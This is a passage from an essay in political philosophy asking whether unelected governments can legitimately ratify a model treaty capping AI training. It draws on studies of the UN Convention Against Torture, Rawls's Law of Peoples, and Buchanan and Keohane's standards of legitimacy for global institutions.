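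The burden also varies by country. The cap would mainly restrict a handful of very large developers, and most autocracies host none of them. If the cap delayed a new malaria drug, people in Burundi might lose a great deal, but the cause would be a limit on firms in California or Hangzhou, and whether Burundi's government had signed would make almost no difference. China is the hard case because it has leading developers and its 1.4 billion people cannot vote on whether to restrain them.

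The conventions for caretaker governments may help identify which parts of the treaty an unelected ruler can accept on its people's behalf. In Australia, a government that has called an election handles ordinary business and emergencies, but by convention avoids major commitments that would bind its successor. An unelected ruler has a weaker claim to represent the people than a caretaker does, and should be able to do no more. A caretaker could probably accept a temporary cap at a stated level, because it reduces a serious risk and a later government can allow the training if the risk turns out to be small, though the delay will have harmed people who needed the medicines it held back. Giving the council power to lower the cap indefinitely, in a treaty that members may be unable to leave, is a major commitment that a caretaker would avoid.

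### Why dictatorships joined the torture convention

An unelected government's consent would at least be evidence of popular support if rulers usually signed treaties because their people wanted them to. Political scientists have studied rulers' reasons for signing in most detail for the 1984 UN Convention Against Torture, which requires states to make torture a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers. Its international monitoring is weak, because a state can join without letting the convention's committee hear complaints against it.

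Democracies that didn't torture joined the UN Convention Against Torture at the highest rates, but among dictatorships, those that tortured more were more likely to join. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, studied 119 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996. On one of his two measures of torture, dictatorships that did not torture never ratified the convention, while those that tortured occasionally ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year and those that tortured frequently at 5.8%.

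Vreeland attributed both the higher levels of torture in some dictatorships and their ratification of the convention against it to political parties. In a dictatorship that bans opposition, people are too frightened to dissent, so the police have less occasion to torture them. Where several parties are legal, some dissent is allowed, but the limits are unclear and more people overstep them. Those parties can also press the ruler for concessions, and joining the convention is a minor one. Statistical models that controlled for wealth, population and other factors were consistent with this explanation. The estimated chance that a dictatorship with little torture would turn to high levels of it the next year was 14% with several legal parties and 7% without. Dictatorships with several parties also signed the convention at two to three times the rate of the others, and most of the models for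 ratification gave a similar figure. Once Vreeland included parties and the other controls, the level of torture no longer had a significant effect on joining. He acknowledged that closed regimes may simply hide their torture better, although the link between parties and torture held when he looked only at countries that later opened up.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, doubted that explanation. They argued that opposition parties would have little reason to demand the convention if it doesn't restrain dictators. In their model, a ruler signs to frighten the opposition. Joining the convention increases a ruler's risk of being prosecuted abroad after leaving office. Augusto Pinochet of Chile, for example, was arrested in London ten years after ratifying it. Only a ruler determined to stay in office would accept that risk,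 and the opposition, understanding this, reduces its efforts.

The model predicts that rulers who sign will last longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes over the same years, partly with Vreeland's data, counting each leader's time in office as a regime. At any given time, leaders of states that had joined the treaty were about half as likely to lose power as comparable leaders of states that had not. With leaders who had inherited the treaty from a predecessor excluded, the figure fell to just over a third. Deaths in civil wars also dropped after signing, though that result depends on the few countries that signed during a war. Torture seems to have declined slightly, but only one of the two measures showed this, and weakly. Hollyer and Rosendorff warn that the survival result is not evidence that signing keeps rulers in power, because in their theory the most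 determined rulers are the ones who sign.

If Vreeland is right, a dictator may sign a treaty because organized groups at home pressed for it, which gives the people a little influence. If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, the dictator signs to threaten those groups. An outsider can't tell from the ratification document which happened, so the signature is poor evidence of what the people want.

It is uncertain how far either explanation would apply to AI. The model treaty doesn't expose former rulers to prosecution, so signing it would not send the signal that Hollyer and Rosendorff describe. Vreeland's mechanism could operate if business groups or legal political parties wanted the country to join. But many rulers would probably sign the model treaty for the chips it offers, whereas the torture convention offered its members little in return.

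### Consent under pressure

Access to chips also creates a problem for premise 1, even for elected governments. A small democracy that depends on imported chips might join even though its parliament dislikes the cap, because the chip-producing states will sell only to members. International law treats its consent as valid because the pressure is economic. Pogge compares consent of this kind to a promise by someone drowning after a boating accident to give their rescuer everything they own. The agreement is rational, but it justifies very little, and even less if the rescuer caused the accident. On this view, poor countries joined the WTO because rich countries had already closed their markets to outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, likewise doubt that weak democracies join such bodies voluntarily.

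Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, points out that domestic law protects weaker parties more than international law does. An American bank that lends to a poor customer must obey laws against predatory lending and discrimination. When the World Bank lends to a poor country, it follows its own rules, and no comparable body of law protects the borrower. A small state negotiating for chips would be in a similar position.

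Pressure doesn't always invalidate consent. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a dangerous drug without a prescription puts pressure on the customer, but the condition is fair because it concerns the danger of the drug. Chip producers could defend their condition the same way if they required only that buyers not use the chips to train models above the cap. If they also demanded votes on the council or a trade concession, they would be exploiting the buyer's dependence. Defenders of the treaty couldn't show that it is good for small states by pointing out that members do better than non-members, since non-members might do badly only because the members had cut them off. Pogge criticizes this inference in debates about trade.

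### Elected governments that defy their voters

Elected governments also make commitments that most of their people oppose. In 1999 Britain ratified a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that forbids the death penalty in peacetime. Surveys found that most of the British public supported the death penalty at the time and continued to until about 2015. If consent requires agreement with the particular treaty, Britain's people did not consent to the protocol any more than Nigeria's consented to the WTO.

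The two cases differ in how freely people could object. British newspapers could attack the protocol, candidates could promise to leave it, and nobody risked prison by joining them. Most voters still chose parties that accepted the protocol, which suggests that they cared more about other things. Under Wenar's test, this kind of silence counts as authorization. Nigerians under Abacha had no safe way to oppose WTO membership, so we can't infer their views from their silence. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks when all the main parties support a treaty, because voters who oppose it then have nobody to vote for.

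Under the model treaty, Canadians who came to oppose the cap could vote out the government that accepted it, but the next government might still be unable to withdraw.

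## Rawls's case for including decent societies that are not liberal

A government might be able to speak for its people without having won an election. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that some societies consult their members seriously enough for democracies to treat those societies as equals, even though their members don't all have an equal vote. If he is right, premise 2 of the consent argument could be true of some unelected governments, although not of the general who dissolved parliament.

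Rawls wanted to work out the foreign policy of a reasonably just democracy, especially how far it should tolerate countries that are not liberal. He wrote about "peoples" instead of states because he rejected the traditional view that a sovereign state may go to war for its own interests and treat its population as it likes. A people, in his sense, has a government, a common culture and a sense of justice, so it will keep to fair terms even when it could gain by breaking them.

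He sorted societies into five kinds:

| Kind of society | Main features | How other peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | Constitutional democracy under its citizens' control | As an equal |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful, respects human rights and consults its members | As an equal |
| Benevolent absolutism | Peaceful and respects human rights, but gives its members no real say | It has a right to defend itself, but not full membership |
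| Burdened society | Lacks the political culture, skills or resources for decent government | Help it until it can govern itself well |
| Outlaw state | Wages war for its own interests or violates human rights | Put pressure on it, and in grave cases use force |

### What makes a people decent

A decent people has no aggressive aims. It may want to spread its influence, but only in ways that leave other societies independent. Rawls also set three conditions for its legal system:

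1. The law secures human rights for everybody. These include subsistence and physical security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, enough liberty of conscience to practise a religion, and the same treatment for similar cases.
2. The law imposes real moral duties, which people can recognize as fitting their own idea of justice. Commands backed only by force don't count.
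3. Judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good, and will defend it in public.

Rawls's list of human rights does not include an equal vote. A decent state may also favour one religion, as long as it persecutes none and helps people who want to emigrate.

Members of a decent society must still have a part in political decisions. Rawls described a "decent consultation hierarchy" in which everyone belongs to a group, such as an association or an occupation, and each group is represented by a body that the government must hear before it decides. Members can object, and officials must answer on the merits. Anyone who finds the answer inadequate can object again, and officials must then reply more fully. A government that dismisses its critics as incompetent is merely paternalistic. For groups that have suffered abuse, such as women in many countries,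 he suggested that most members of the body representing them should come from the group itself.

Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest political and judicial offices, but people of other faiths worship without fear, keep most other civic rights and can reach the higher ranks of the army. Its theologians treat jihad as a spiritual duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Representatives of the country's groups raise their objections with the government in assemblies. Dissent has led to important reforms in women's rights, because the judges agreed that existing rules did not fit the country's own idea of the common good.

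Rawls did not claim that a country like Kazanistan exists, though he cited the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Christians and Jews as a precedent. He thought such a country was the best anyone could realistically hope for. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, called this a counsel of despair.

### The second original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defended principles for a single country with a thought experiment called the original position. Imaginary representatives of the citizens choose the principles behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know the religion, wealth or talents of the person they represent, so they can't design the rules to favour that person. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls repeated the thought experiment at the international level.

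This time each representative acts for a whole people. The liberal peoples go first. Each of their representatives knows that the society they act for is liberal, but not the size of its territory or population, its strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development. They want to protect their people's independence, security, free institutions and standing as an equal.

They also have less to choose from than the citizens' representatives did. Rawls gave them eight principles, mostly from existing international law, and left them to debate the interpretation:

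1. Peoples are free and independent.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They go to war only in self-defence.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent decent government.

The representatives would not replace these principles with a rule to maximize total welfare, because no people would agree to suffer whenever another people gained more.

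The representatives would also set up joint organizations for trade and lending, and a confederation like the United Nations. A representative who does not know how large their people's economy is has good reason to want fair trade rules. Similarly, one who did not know which peoples hosted the leading AI developers might accept a cap on training, but would probably refuse to exempt the laboratories of the strongest states.

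Rawls then repeated the procedure for decent peoples. They do not seek conquest, so they accept an equal starting position as fair. They care about their members' human rights and welfare, and about their own security and independence. They value trade and want help in emergencies. They would therefore choose the same eight principles.

Rawls's conclusion that decent peoples would accept the same international principles as liberal peoples follows partly from his definition of decency, which already includes peacefulness and respect for human rights. But he only wanted to check that a liberal foreign policy would be reasonable from a point of view that is not liberal. He also saw nothing inconsistent in treating a people as an equal abroad when its own members are unequal at home, just as a government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals although only the Catholic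 Church is hierarchical.

### Reasons for toleration

Rawls thought that tolerating decent peoples meant more than leaving them alone. Liberal peoples should accept them as full members of international society, with the same rights and the same duty to give reasons for what they do. He conceded that decent societies are unjust by liberal standards and believed that liberal democracy is better, so he needed a reason why liberal peoples should not press them to change.

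Rawls's main reason was mutual respect. People value their own culture and its public life, and they resent outsiders who treat their society as inferior. Liberal peoples would therefore need a strong justification for denying respect to a decent society, and they would not have one, because its government protects human rights and listens to dissent.

Rawls also expected that respecting decent societies would encourage them to reform. A decent society can already change through dissent, and its members may be more willing to adopt liberal institutions if nobody forces them to. He even opposed subsidies from liberal governments to countries that liberalize, though private citizens could raise money for the purpose. The claim that respect encourages reform is an empirical prediction, and Rawls gave little evidence for it.

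### Dissenters inside a decent people

A liberal state tolerates citizens whose religions are not liberal, and in an earlier essay Rawls argued that liberal peoples should tolerate some nonliberal societies for similar reasons. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, objected that the two cases are too different. A strict religious community in Canada cannot stop a member from leaving and running for parliament, whereas a Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be prime minister has to convert or emigrate. Tan traced the problem to Rawls's general idea of toleration, so applying that idea more carefully abroad would not solve it.

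Thomas Pogge, who criticized the treaty privileges of dictators, asked in *Rawls on International Justice* (2001) why people who reject liberalism deserve accommodation abroad but not at home. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, he pointed out that the second original position gives no weight to the interests of individuals. The representatives care only about keeping their people independent and well governed, even though liberal and decent peoples are both supposed to care about their members' welfare. The worst-off members of a decent society may then suffer from decisions they had no part in. Pogge was writing mainly about economic inequality, but his point also applies to AI. A government could accept a very low cap on AI development in exchange for a trade concession that enriches its leading families, while patients wait longer for new medicines.

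Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, defends him by stressing that the theory is about foreign policy. It limits what liberal governments may enforce abroad, but dissenters in a decent society can still have a just complaint, and citizens and campaign groups in liberal countries are free to support them. Freeman also distinguishes human rights, which any system of social cooperation needs, from the rights that democratic cooperation needs. *Tolerating Decent Societies* offers the related defence that tolerating a decent society is a matter of principle, because the criteria for decency describe the institutions a society needs to make legitimate decisions of its own.

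These replies give liberal governments a good reason not to force Kazanistan to change. But, like Walzer's defence of undemocratic states, they concern only what outsiders may do, so they are no answer to a Christian there who objects to a treaty its rulers have signed.

### Cohen on whether democracy is a human right

Joshua Cohen's *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* comes closer to answering that objection. Cohen thinks justice requires democracy everywhere, but denies that democracy is a human right. In his account, human rights are urgent standards to which the whole world may hold every society, and people from different traditions must be able to share the reasons for them. They protect membership, meaning that a society gives due weight to each person's good when it makes decisions. Democracy requires more, including equal rights to take part and an equal opportunity for political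 influence.

A society can respect membership through what Cohen calls collective self-determination. This requires its decisions to come from an accountable process that represents the diverse interests and opinions of the people subject to them. Everyone must be able to dissent and appeal, and the government must normally publicly explain its decisions in terms of the common good. Kazanistan could meet these conditions even if it gave some groups more weight than others.

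Cohen gives three reasons for not demanding more as a human right. First, self-determination is valuable in itself, and democratic ideas may have little support in a country's traditions. Second, reasonable people disagree about justice, so the standard for all societies should be less demanding than any one view of it. Third, most people accept that citizens can have a duty to obey laws that are not perfectly just. If the members of a society have that duty, outsiders should not use force to overturn the arrangements behind those laws.

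This last argument bears on premise 2. If a law binds people because their institutions gave due weight to their good, a treaty that went through the same institutions could bind them too. Such a process is a much better basis than acquiescence, because people could object safely and officials had to answer them. It is still weaker than election, since people can't vote out an official who answers badly.

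One objection is that only democracies reliably protect people from famine and tyranny. Cohen answers that countries without democracy usually lack other protections too. China had no free press or rule of law during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, so it is hard to say how much of the disaster was due to the lack of elections. This is fair, but it also means that there are few examples of societies that keep those other protections without democracy. Rawls admitted that full democratic rights may be necessary to prevent human rights violations. He was asking whether we can imagine a decent society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed, but the members of an AI treaty would have to judge actual governments.

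### Buchanan's vanished world

Allen Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, accepted Rawls's idea of representatives choosing rules for peoples, but thought they would choose different rules from the ones Rawls proposed. He argued that Rawls had written rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of self-contained states. In the real world, global economic and political institutions strongly affect how well each country does, and many states contain populations that do not form a single people.

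Rawls anticipated some of this. He deliberately simplified by starting with peoples united by "common sympathies", and hoped the principles would later help with harder cases. He also said peoples should correct any unjustified distributive effects of their joint organizations.

Buchanan's objection is strong in the case of AI. A government may be decent at home and still sign the treaty only to keep its supply of chips. And if a minority within a state regards itself as a separate people, the government may be able to speak only for the majority.

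### Rawls in research on AI

Some AI researchers have used Rawls's ideas to decide how AI systems should behave. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, considered three ways to choose principles for AI systems when people disagree about values. The first was to look for principles that people with different beliefs can all endorse, such as human rights. The second was to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and the third was to combine their views by voting or similar methods. In 2022 Gabriel argued that Rawls's principles of domestic justice apply to AI because it now helps shape the basic institutions of society.

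In 2023, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in five experiments with 2,508 participants, who chose a rule for an AI assistant in a computer game about harvesting trees. Participants who did not know whether their position would be good or bad were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off player.

In this research the veil of ignorance covers individuals, so it does not tell us which governments can speak for their people. But the human-rights option reopens the dispute between Rawls and his critics, because a list of rights that every decent people could accept would not include an equal vote.

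### Testing real governments

To decide whether an unelected government can ratify the model treaty for its people, the other members would have to check at least the following:

- whether it has attacked other countries or tried to dominate them
- whether anyone there faces slavery, torture or religious persecution
- whether the courts treat similar cases alike, and officials defend the law in public
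- whether every group has a body that includes its own members and that the government must hear
- whether people can criticize a decision safely and get a proper answer
- whether people can leave

Before ratifying the treaty, the government would also have to consult groups such as engineers, patients, and minorities who fear AI surveillance, and answer their objections. It would have to do so again whenever the council proposed to change the cap.

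Many authoritarian governments would fail Rawls's test of decency. Myanmar's military rulers fail because of their operations against the Rohingya, and Russia's government fails because it invaded Ukraine. On the evidence below, China, whose participation matters most, is not a decent people either. It has a formal consultative body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, in which representatives of professions, ethnic minorities and recognized religions advise the government. But the Communist Party controls who sits there, and people who publicly oppose the Party's rule can go to prison. In 2022 the UN human rights office also concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

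Oman comes closer to Rawls's idea of a decent society, since it has an elected consultative council and lets Christians and Hindus worship, but criticizing the sultan is a crime. Singapore, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, has a stronger claim because it is at peace with its neighbours and has opposition members in its parliament. But it has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses since 1972, and Rawls requires that a decent society persecute no religion.

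V-Dem's categories therefore don't determine which societies are decent. A monarchy without elections could count as decent, while an elected government that persecutes a minority would not. Democracies can also fail through aggression. Rawls criticized the United States for overturning democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and held that any society that goes to war for wealth or power becomes an outlaw state. Cohen calls even the less demanding standard of human rights "exacting", and thinks meeting it would make hundreds of millions of lives immeasurably better. Accepting decent peoples would probably add only a few governments to those that can speak for their people.

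### Agreements made for safety alone

Well-ordered peoples may publicly criticize outlaw states, deny them economic help, exclude them from beneficial cooperation and, in grave cases, use force against them. Rawls thought that choosing among these depends mostly on political judgement, with little help from philosophy.

Keeping a government out of an AI treaty would be risky if it controlled some of the world's largest data centres. Rawls's theory allows a different kind of agreement, a modus vivendi, which each side keeps only because breaking it would be against its interests. Rawls contrasted this with "stability for the right reasons", in which peoples follow the rules because they accept them as fair. A modus vivendi lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, but it can develop into something better. Religious toleration, for example, began as a truce between hostile faiths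 and later became a moral principle.

Canada and China could each join the model treaty on these terms out of fear of what the other might train. Inspections would then be essential, since neither could rely on the other's sense of fairness. Rawls thought well-ordered peoples could easily ban nuclear weapons among themselves, but had to keep some while outlaw states existed. By the same reasoning, democracies might insist on keeping enough licensed computing power to respond if another member secretly broke the cap.

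Such a truce could make both populations safer, but it would not give people in China a duty based on consent, because they would have had no real part in the decision. Rawls's theory also would not entitle their government to an equal seat on the council, although the government might refuse to sign without one.

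## Standards of legitimacy proposed for global institutions

If consent were the only source of legitimacy, the authority created by the model treaty would have no right to make rules for most of humanity, even if Rawls's decent peoples counted as consenting. Several philosophers avoid this result by judging an institution on how it makes its rules, what good it does and who can criticize it, and they treat the consent of governments as one condition among several. Many of these proposals build on Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 article about bodies such as the WTO and the UN Security Council.

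### A right to rule that falls short of justice

Buchanan and Keohane define a legitimate institution as one that has a right to rule. Its officials are justified in making rules and setting penalties for breaking them, and the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. These reasons apply whether or not people think a particular rule is good. For example, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has a content-independent reason to follow even the rules they think are bad. A developer that respected the AI authority's cap only when it agreed that a training run was dangerous would not be treating the authority as legitimate.

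The standard of legitimacy has to be less demanding than justice because people use it to agree on which institutions to support. Governments may all agree that they need an institution to regulate trade, or AI, and still disagree about which one. If each supported only the institution it considered perfectly just, none would get enough support to work. On this view, refusing to support imperfect institutions would also be self-defeating, because the world cannot become more just without institutions that function.

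### Why state consent and global democracy both fail

Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not sufficient for legitimacy, because many governments have no right to rule at home and so cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. Requiring every state's consent might protect weak states from strong ones, but they think this would not justify letting any tyranny deny legitimacy to a valuable institution. They also argue that weak states form the majority in most international bodies and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside such bodies than inside them.

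*The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Schaffer 2010) questions whether weak states are safer inside international institutions. It notes that the UN would not exist without its commitment to state consent, and treats weak states' safety as an open question because not every institution gives them equal representation. Under the model treaty, a small state must accept whatever cap the council sets if it joins, and may lose its chips if it stays out. Whether joining protects it depends largely on how the council votes.

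The opposite proposal is to give everyone in the world an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane reply that the conditions for this do not exist, because the world has no political structure through which people could control global institutions and no global public that regularly discusses common problems. A federation built from existing states would include many undemocratic ones. Elections would not be enough either, because a democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials. Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa add in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* that countries have very different stakes in global rules. Trade, for example, makes up a much smaller share of the American economy than of many others.

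*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) makes a different argument against global democracy. Lefkowitz argues that people have a duty to submit to common laws only where they can't treat each other justly without them. Countries that can avoid harming one another may leave the rest to voluntary agreements. But he names climate policy as one of the few matters in which everyone on Earth has a large and roughly equal stake. If a model trained in one country could cause a catastrophe in all of them, AI would be another such matter, and his argument would give little reason to leave limits on its development to voluntary agreement.

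### The continuing consent of democratic states

Consent is much more plausible as a source of legitimacy when it comes from a democracy. Buchanan and Keohane accept that imposing rules on a democratic state without its agreement would normally violate its people's right to govern themselves. But that right doesn't protect a majority that persecutes a minority, and an institution set up to prevent unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy fighting one objected. Some democracies may also prefer isolation, as Switzerland did when it stayed out of the UN until 2002. Buchanan and Keohane therefore adopt a presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Members could renew their consent by reaffirming the founding treaty at intervals. The model treaty has no such procedure and no withdrawal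 clause, so a democracy's ratification would be weaker evidence of its people's wishes each year.

They give several reasons why democratic consent is not enough. Weak democracies may have no real choice about joining. Even at home, voters have little influence over officials' daily decisions, and a global body adds more layers of delegation. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens and have little reason to care about anyone else. Since democracies tended to be richer when the article appeared, an institution that answered only to them could harm the world's poorest people.

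Under this standard, whether an autocratic government consents or refuses does not affect the institution's legitimacy. The three quarters of humanity who live under autocracies get no vote of their own either, and Buchanan and Keohane rely instead on their other tests to protect these people's interests.

Schaffer asks why democratic consent should be necessary at all if it is so often involuntary and diluted. One possible answer is that consent serves as a warning system. We learn little about what a small democracy's people want when it signs because it needs chips, but we learn a lot if it refuses despite needing them. Consent can therefore be too weak to justify an institution even though its absence is good evidence that something is wrong.

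His other question, whose consent counts and for how much, is harder. The standard has no rule for weighing Iceland's consent against India's, or for what to do when democracies disagree. An AI authority would face both problems immediately. India's people would be excluded from the calculation under V-Dem's classification of democracies but might dominate it under another. If 80 smaller democracies ratified the model treaty without the United States, the presumption would give no clear answer.

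### Three tests of what the institution does

Buchanan and Keohane call their first test of conduct minimal moral acceptability. An institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced occupation. It does not have to do all the good it could. They warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the money and nobody else is acting. The AI authority would not become illegitimate by failing to share the medical benefits of AI with poor countries, unless somebody showed that this was its job. It could fail the test if its sanctions cut off chips and repeatedly shut down hospitals or food distribution as a result.

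Comparative benefit requires an institution to provide something people could not get without it. Its legitimacy is also in question if a much better alternative is feasible and the burden of switching to it is reasonable. The alternatives to the model treaty include no treaty and a looser agreement on testing and incident reports, like the Paris Declaration. The comparison depends on how dangerous large training runs are. Someone who expects a catastrophe without a cap will think almost any functioning authority meets this standard, while someone who thinks the danger is small will focus mainly on the medicines the cap would delay.

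Institutional integrity means an institution roughly does what it claims to do. Their main example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions in the 1990s to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own accountability procedures. They also cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) enforced its loan conditions less strictly in the 1990s when a borrower had powerful friends. An AI authority would fail in the same way if it enforced its rules strictly against small firms but found reasons to license the laboratories of its strongest members.

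An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it passes and the more fully it passes them. The 2006 article allows that even a serious failure might be excusable if the institution could correct it and life without the institution would be bad enough. Keohane's *Governance and Legitimacy* (2007) is stricter about two of the tests. It treats an institution that fails on moral acceptability or comparative benefit as illegitimate, but treats integrity as a matter of degree. The stricter version seems safer for AI, because people who fear extinction could otherwise excuse nearly anything an authority did, including serious human rights abuses.

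Schaffer objects that comparative benefit is an empty standard until we know whose benefit counts. A scheme to stop irregular migration might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries but harm the people who wanted to migrate. Similarly, the cap might benefit everyone who fears a disaster but harm patients who would accept some risk for a cure. Schaffer also doubts the list of basic rights because he thinks it rests on agreement among a small group of philosophers. This objection seems less serious, since few governments openly defend slavery or starvation, although many disagree about what else belongs on the list.

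### Openness to informed criticism

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests. They can look up which states have joined and which of those are democracies, but they don't see how officials make decisions. People also disagree about what the institution should try to achieve. For both reasons, Buchanan and Keohane also require that informed outsiders be able to examine the institution and challenge its goals.

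People must be able to get an institution's information cheaply and understand it, and they must have a reason to use it, so publishing documents is not enough. Officials must also justify their more important policies in public and give critics time to respond. An institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mostly to its largest donors. Critics must therefore be able to question who holds an institution to account and whether it meets its current standards.

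Outside organizations, such as campaign groups and researchers, do much of the monitoring and pass what they find to legislatures that can impose penalties. Officials have a reason to behave well because they never know exactly what these groups have found or when someone will connect it. If the institution refuses to cooperate, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer assumes the worst about a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it.

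An AI authority would have better reasons for secrecy than most institutions. A licence application might include trade secrets, security weaknesses or a description of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The authority could still publish its reasons for each refusal and each change in the cap, and let vetted outside experts check the rest. A bigger difficulty is that independent critics need freedom to work, so people in an autocracy would depend on organizations in other countries to notice when the authority harmed them. Those organizations might know little about their lives.

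Schaffer thinks this whole part of the standard mistakes political disagreement for a lack of knowledge, because more information won't bring together people who want different things. He is right about part of the problem. Two people could accept the same estimate of the danger from a training run and disagree about whether a cure for Alzheimer's is worth that danger. Buchanan and Keohane can reply that they want critics to argue about goals as well as facts, and that an institution that has to hear the argument is better than one that doesn't. But their standard does not settle who sets the cap when the argument ends.

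### Whether a useful institution can demand obedience

Tom Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, raises a more basic objection. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he argues that the standard may show that an institution does good things without showing that anybody has a content-independent reason to obey it. Even if most of its orders are good, people might have reason to follow only those.

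Lefkowitz answers that people are bad at telling which orders are good. Politicians know little about foreigners and have strong incentives to favour their own voters, so they may treat people elsewhere more justly by deferring to an institution, even when they think it is wrong, than by trusting their own judgement. This idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. An institution that passes the tests gives politicians evidence that its officials are trying in good faith to be fair.

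Christiano gives a counterexample to Raz's condition. A chemist who hates the Nazis agrees to run their weapons factory because he is a worse scientist than the person who would replace him, so production will be slower under him. To keep the job, he has to treat his orders as binding. He does more good by following them than by acting on his own judgement, but the Nazis have no authority over him. The example shows that Raz's condition is not sufficient. It is less of a problem for Buchanan and Keohane, whose requirement of minimal moral acceptability excludes the Nazis.

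Lefkowitz's argument is also unusually strong for AI. A developer deciding whether its own model is safe to train has a great deal of money at stake, and a government making that decision about a leading domestic company may fear falling behind a rival. Both therefore have reason to distrust their own judgement. The authority exists to stop developers that would obey only the refusals to permit training that they agree with. But the argument works only if the authority's judgement is better than theirs, and nobody can know that until it has a track record.

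### Christiano's fair association

Christiano's proposal still bases legitimacy on consent but sets stricter conditions for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle is that international institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states, most of them democracies, have consented to them through fair negotiation, and that the institutions don't systematically undermine basic human interests and rights.

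He relies on states because no other large institutions do as well at holding power accountable to people. Democracies took centuries to build, and a world parliament that overruled them could damage these valuable institutions before there was anything to replace them. He also values experiment. Nobody knows for certain how to end global poverty, so a state that doubts one plan in good faith should be free to decline it and propose another. But he holds that governments have a moral duty to pursue certain shared aims, such as peace and the prevention of environmental disaster, and that a state may not refuse merely to benefit from others' efforts. Preventing an AI catastrophe closely resembles these aims, though he does not list it.

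Fair negotiation requires more than the absence of force or deception. Christiano thinks states should have equal bargaining power, or power proportional to their population and their stake in the outcome, so that people have an equal say when their states negotiate for them. Besson, an international lawyer, similarly holds that a democratic state's consent must be free, fair and informed. In practice, bargaining power depends heavily on wealth. Christiano's partial remedies are open conferences, where rich countries don't like to be seen exploiting poor ones, and coalitions of developing countries that work like trade unions.

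These remedies would be hard to apply in negotiations over the model treaty, because a coalition of chip importers would have little to withhold except its members' signatures. Those signatures would still give the coalition some leverage, because a cap works better when fewer states stay outside it.

In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez raises a different problem, that national democracies are biased towards their own citizens. Christiano concedes that rich democracies give too little aid and have often missed their own climate targets. But he denies that the bias is inherent, since some countries give much more than others, and he expects people to care more about foreigners when they have to negotiate with them on fair terms. The larger weakness is that his conditions seldom hold, because most governments are not highly representative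 and most bargaining is unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that on this principle the present international system may not be very legitimate.

### Pettit's standard of non-domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when they live under a power they do not control, a condition he calls domination. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. A state avoids dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling what it does. In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit extended this ideal to the international order, arguing that peoples with representative states should arrange things so that neither other states nor international agencies dominate them, and should help other peoples reach the same position.

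On Pettit's view, the model treaty has a fault that the other standards might not reveal. The council can lower the cap over a member's objection, and the member may be unable to leave. Even if the council never used that power unreasonably, its members would be at its mercy. Likewise, a chip supplier that could ruin a small country's economy dominates that country even if it never threatens to do so. But Pettit's ideal also provides a reason to create an authority. If a few companies can build systems that endanger everyone, and the public has no control over those companies, they already dominate the rest of us.

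His standard is hard to apply because control comes in degrees. Canada would have one seat on the council, some influence over its allies and the option of accepting expulsion, but it is unclear how much control that would give it. People in autocracies would control neither the council nor the government representing them on it, even if that government had as much power there as any other member.

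### Scherz's graded standards

Scherz's *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power* argues that more powerful institutions should meet stricter standards of legitimacy, whereas most proposals apply a single standard to every institution. Scherz reasons that rules threaten people's freedom by narrowing the lives they can choose and by subjecting them to decisions they did not help to make, and that this threat grows with the power of whoever makes the rules.

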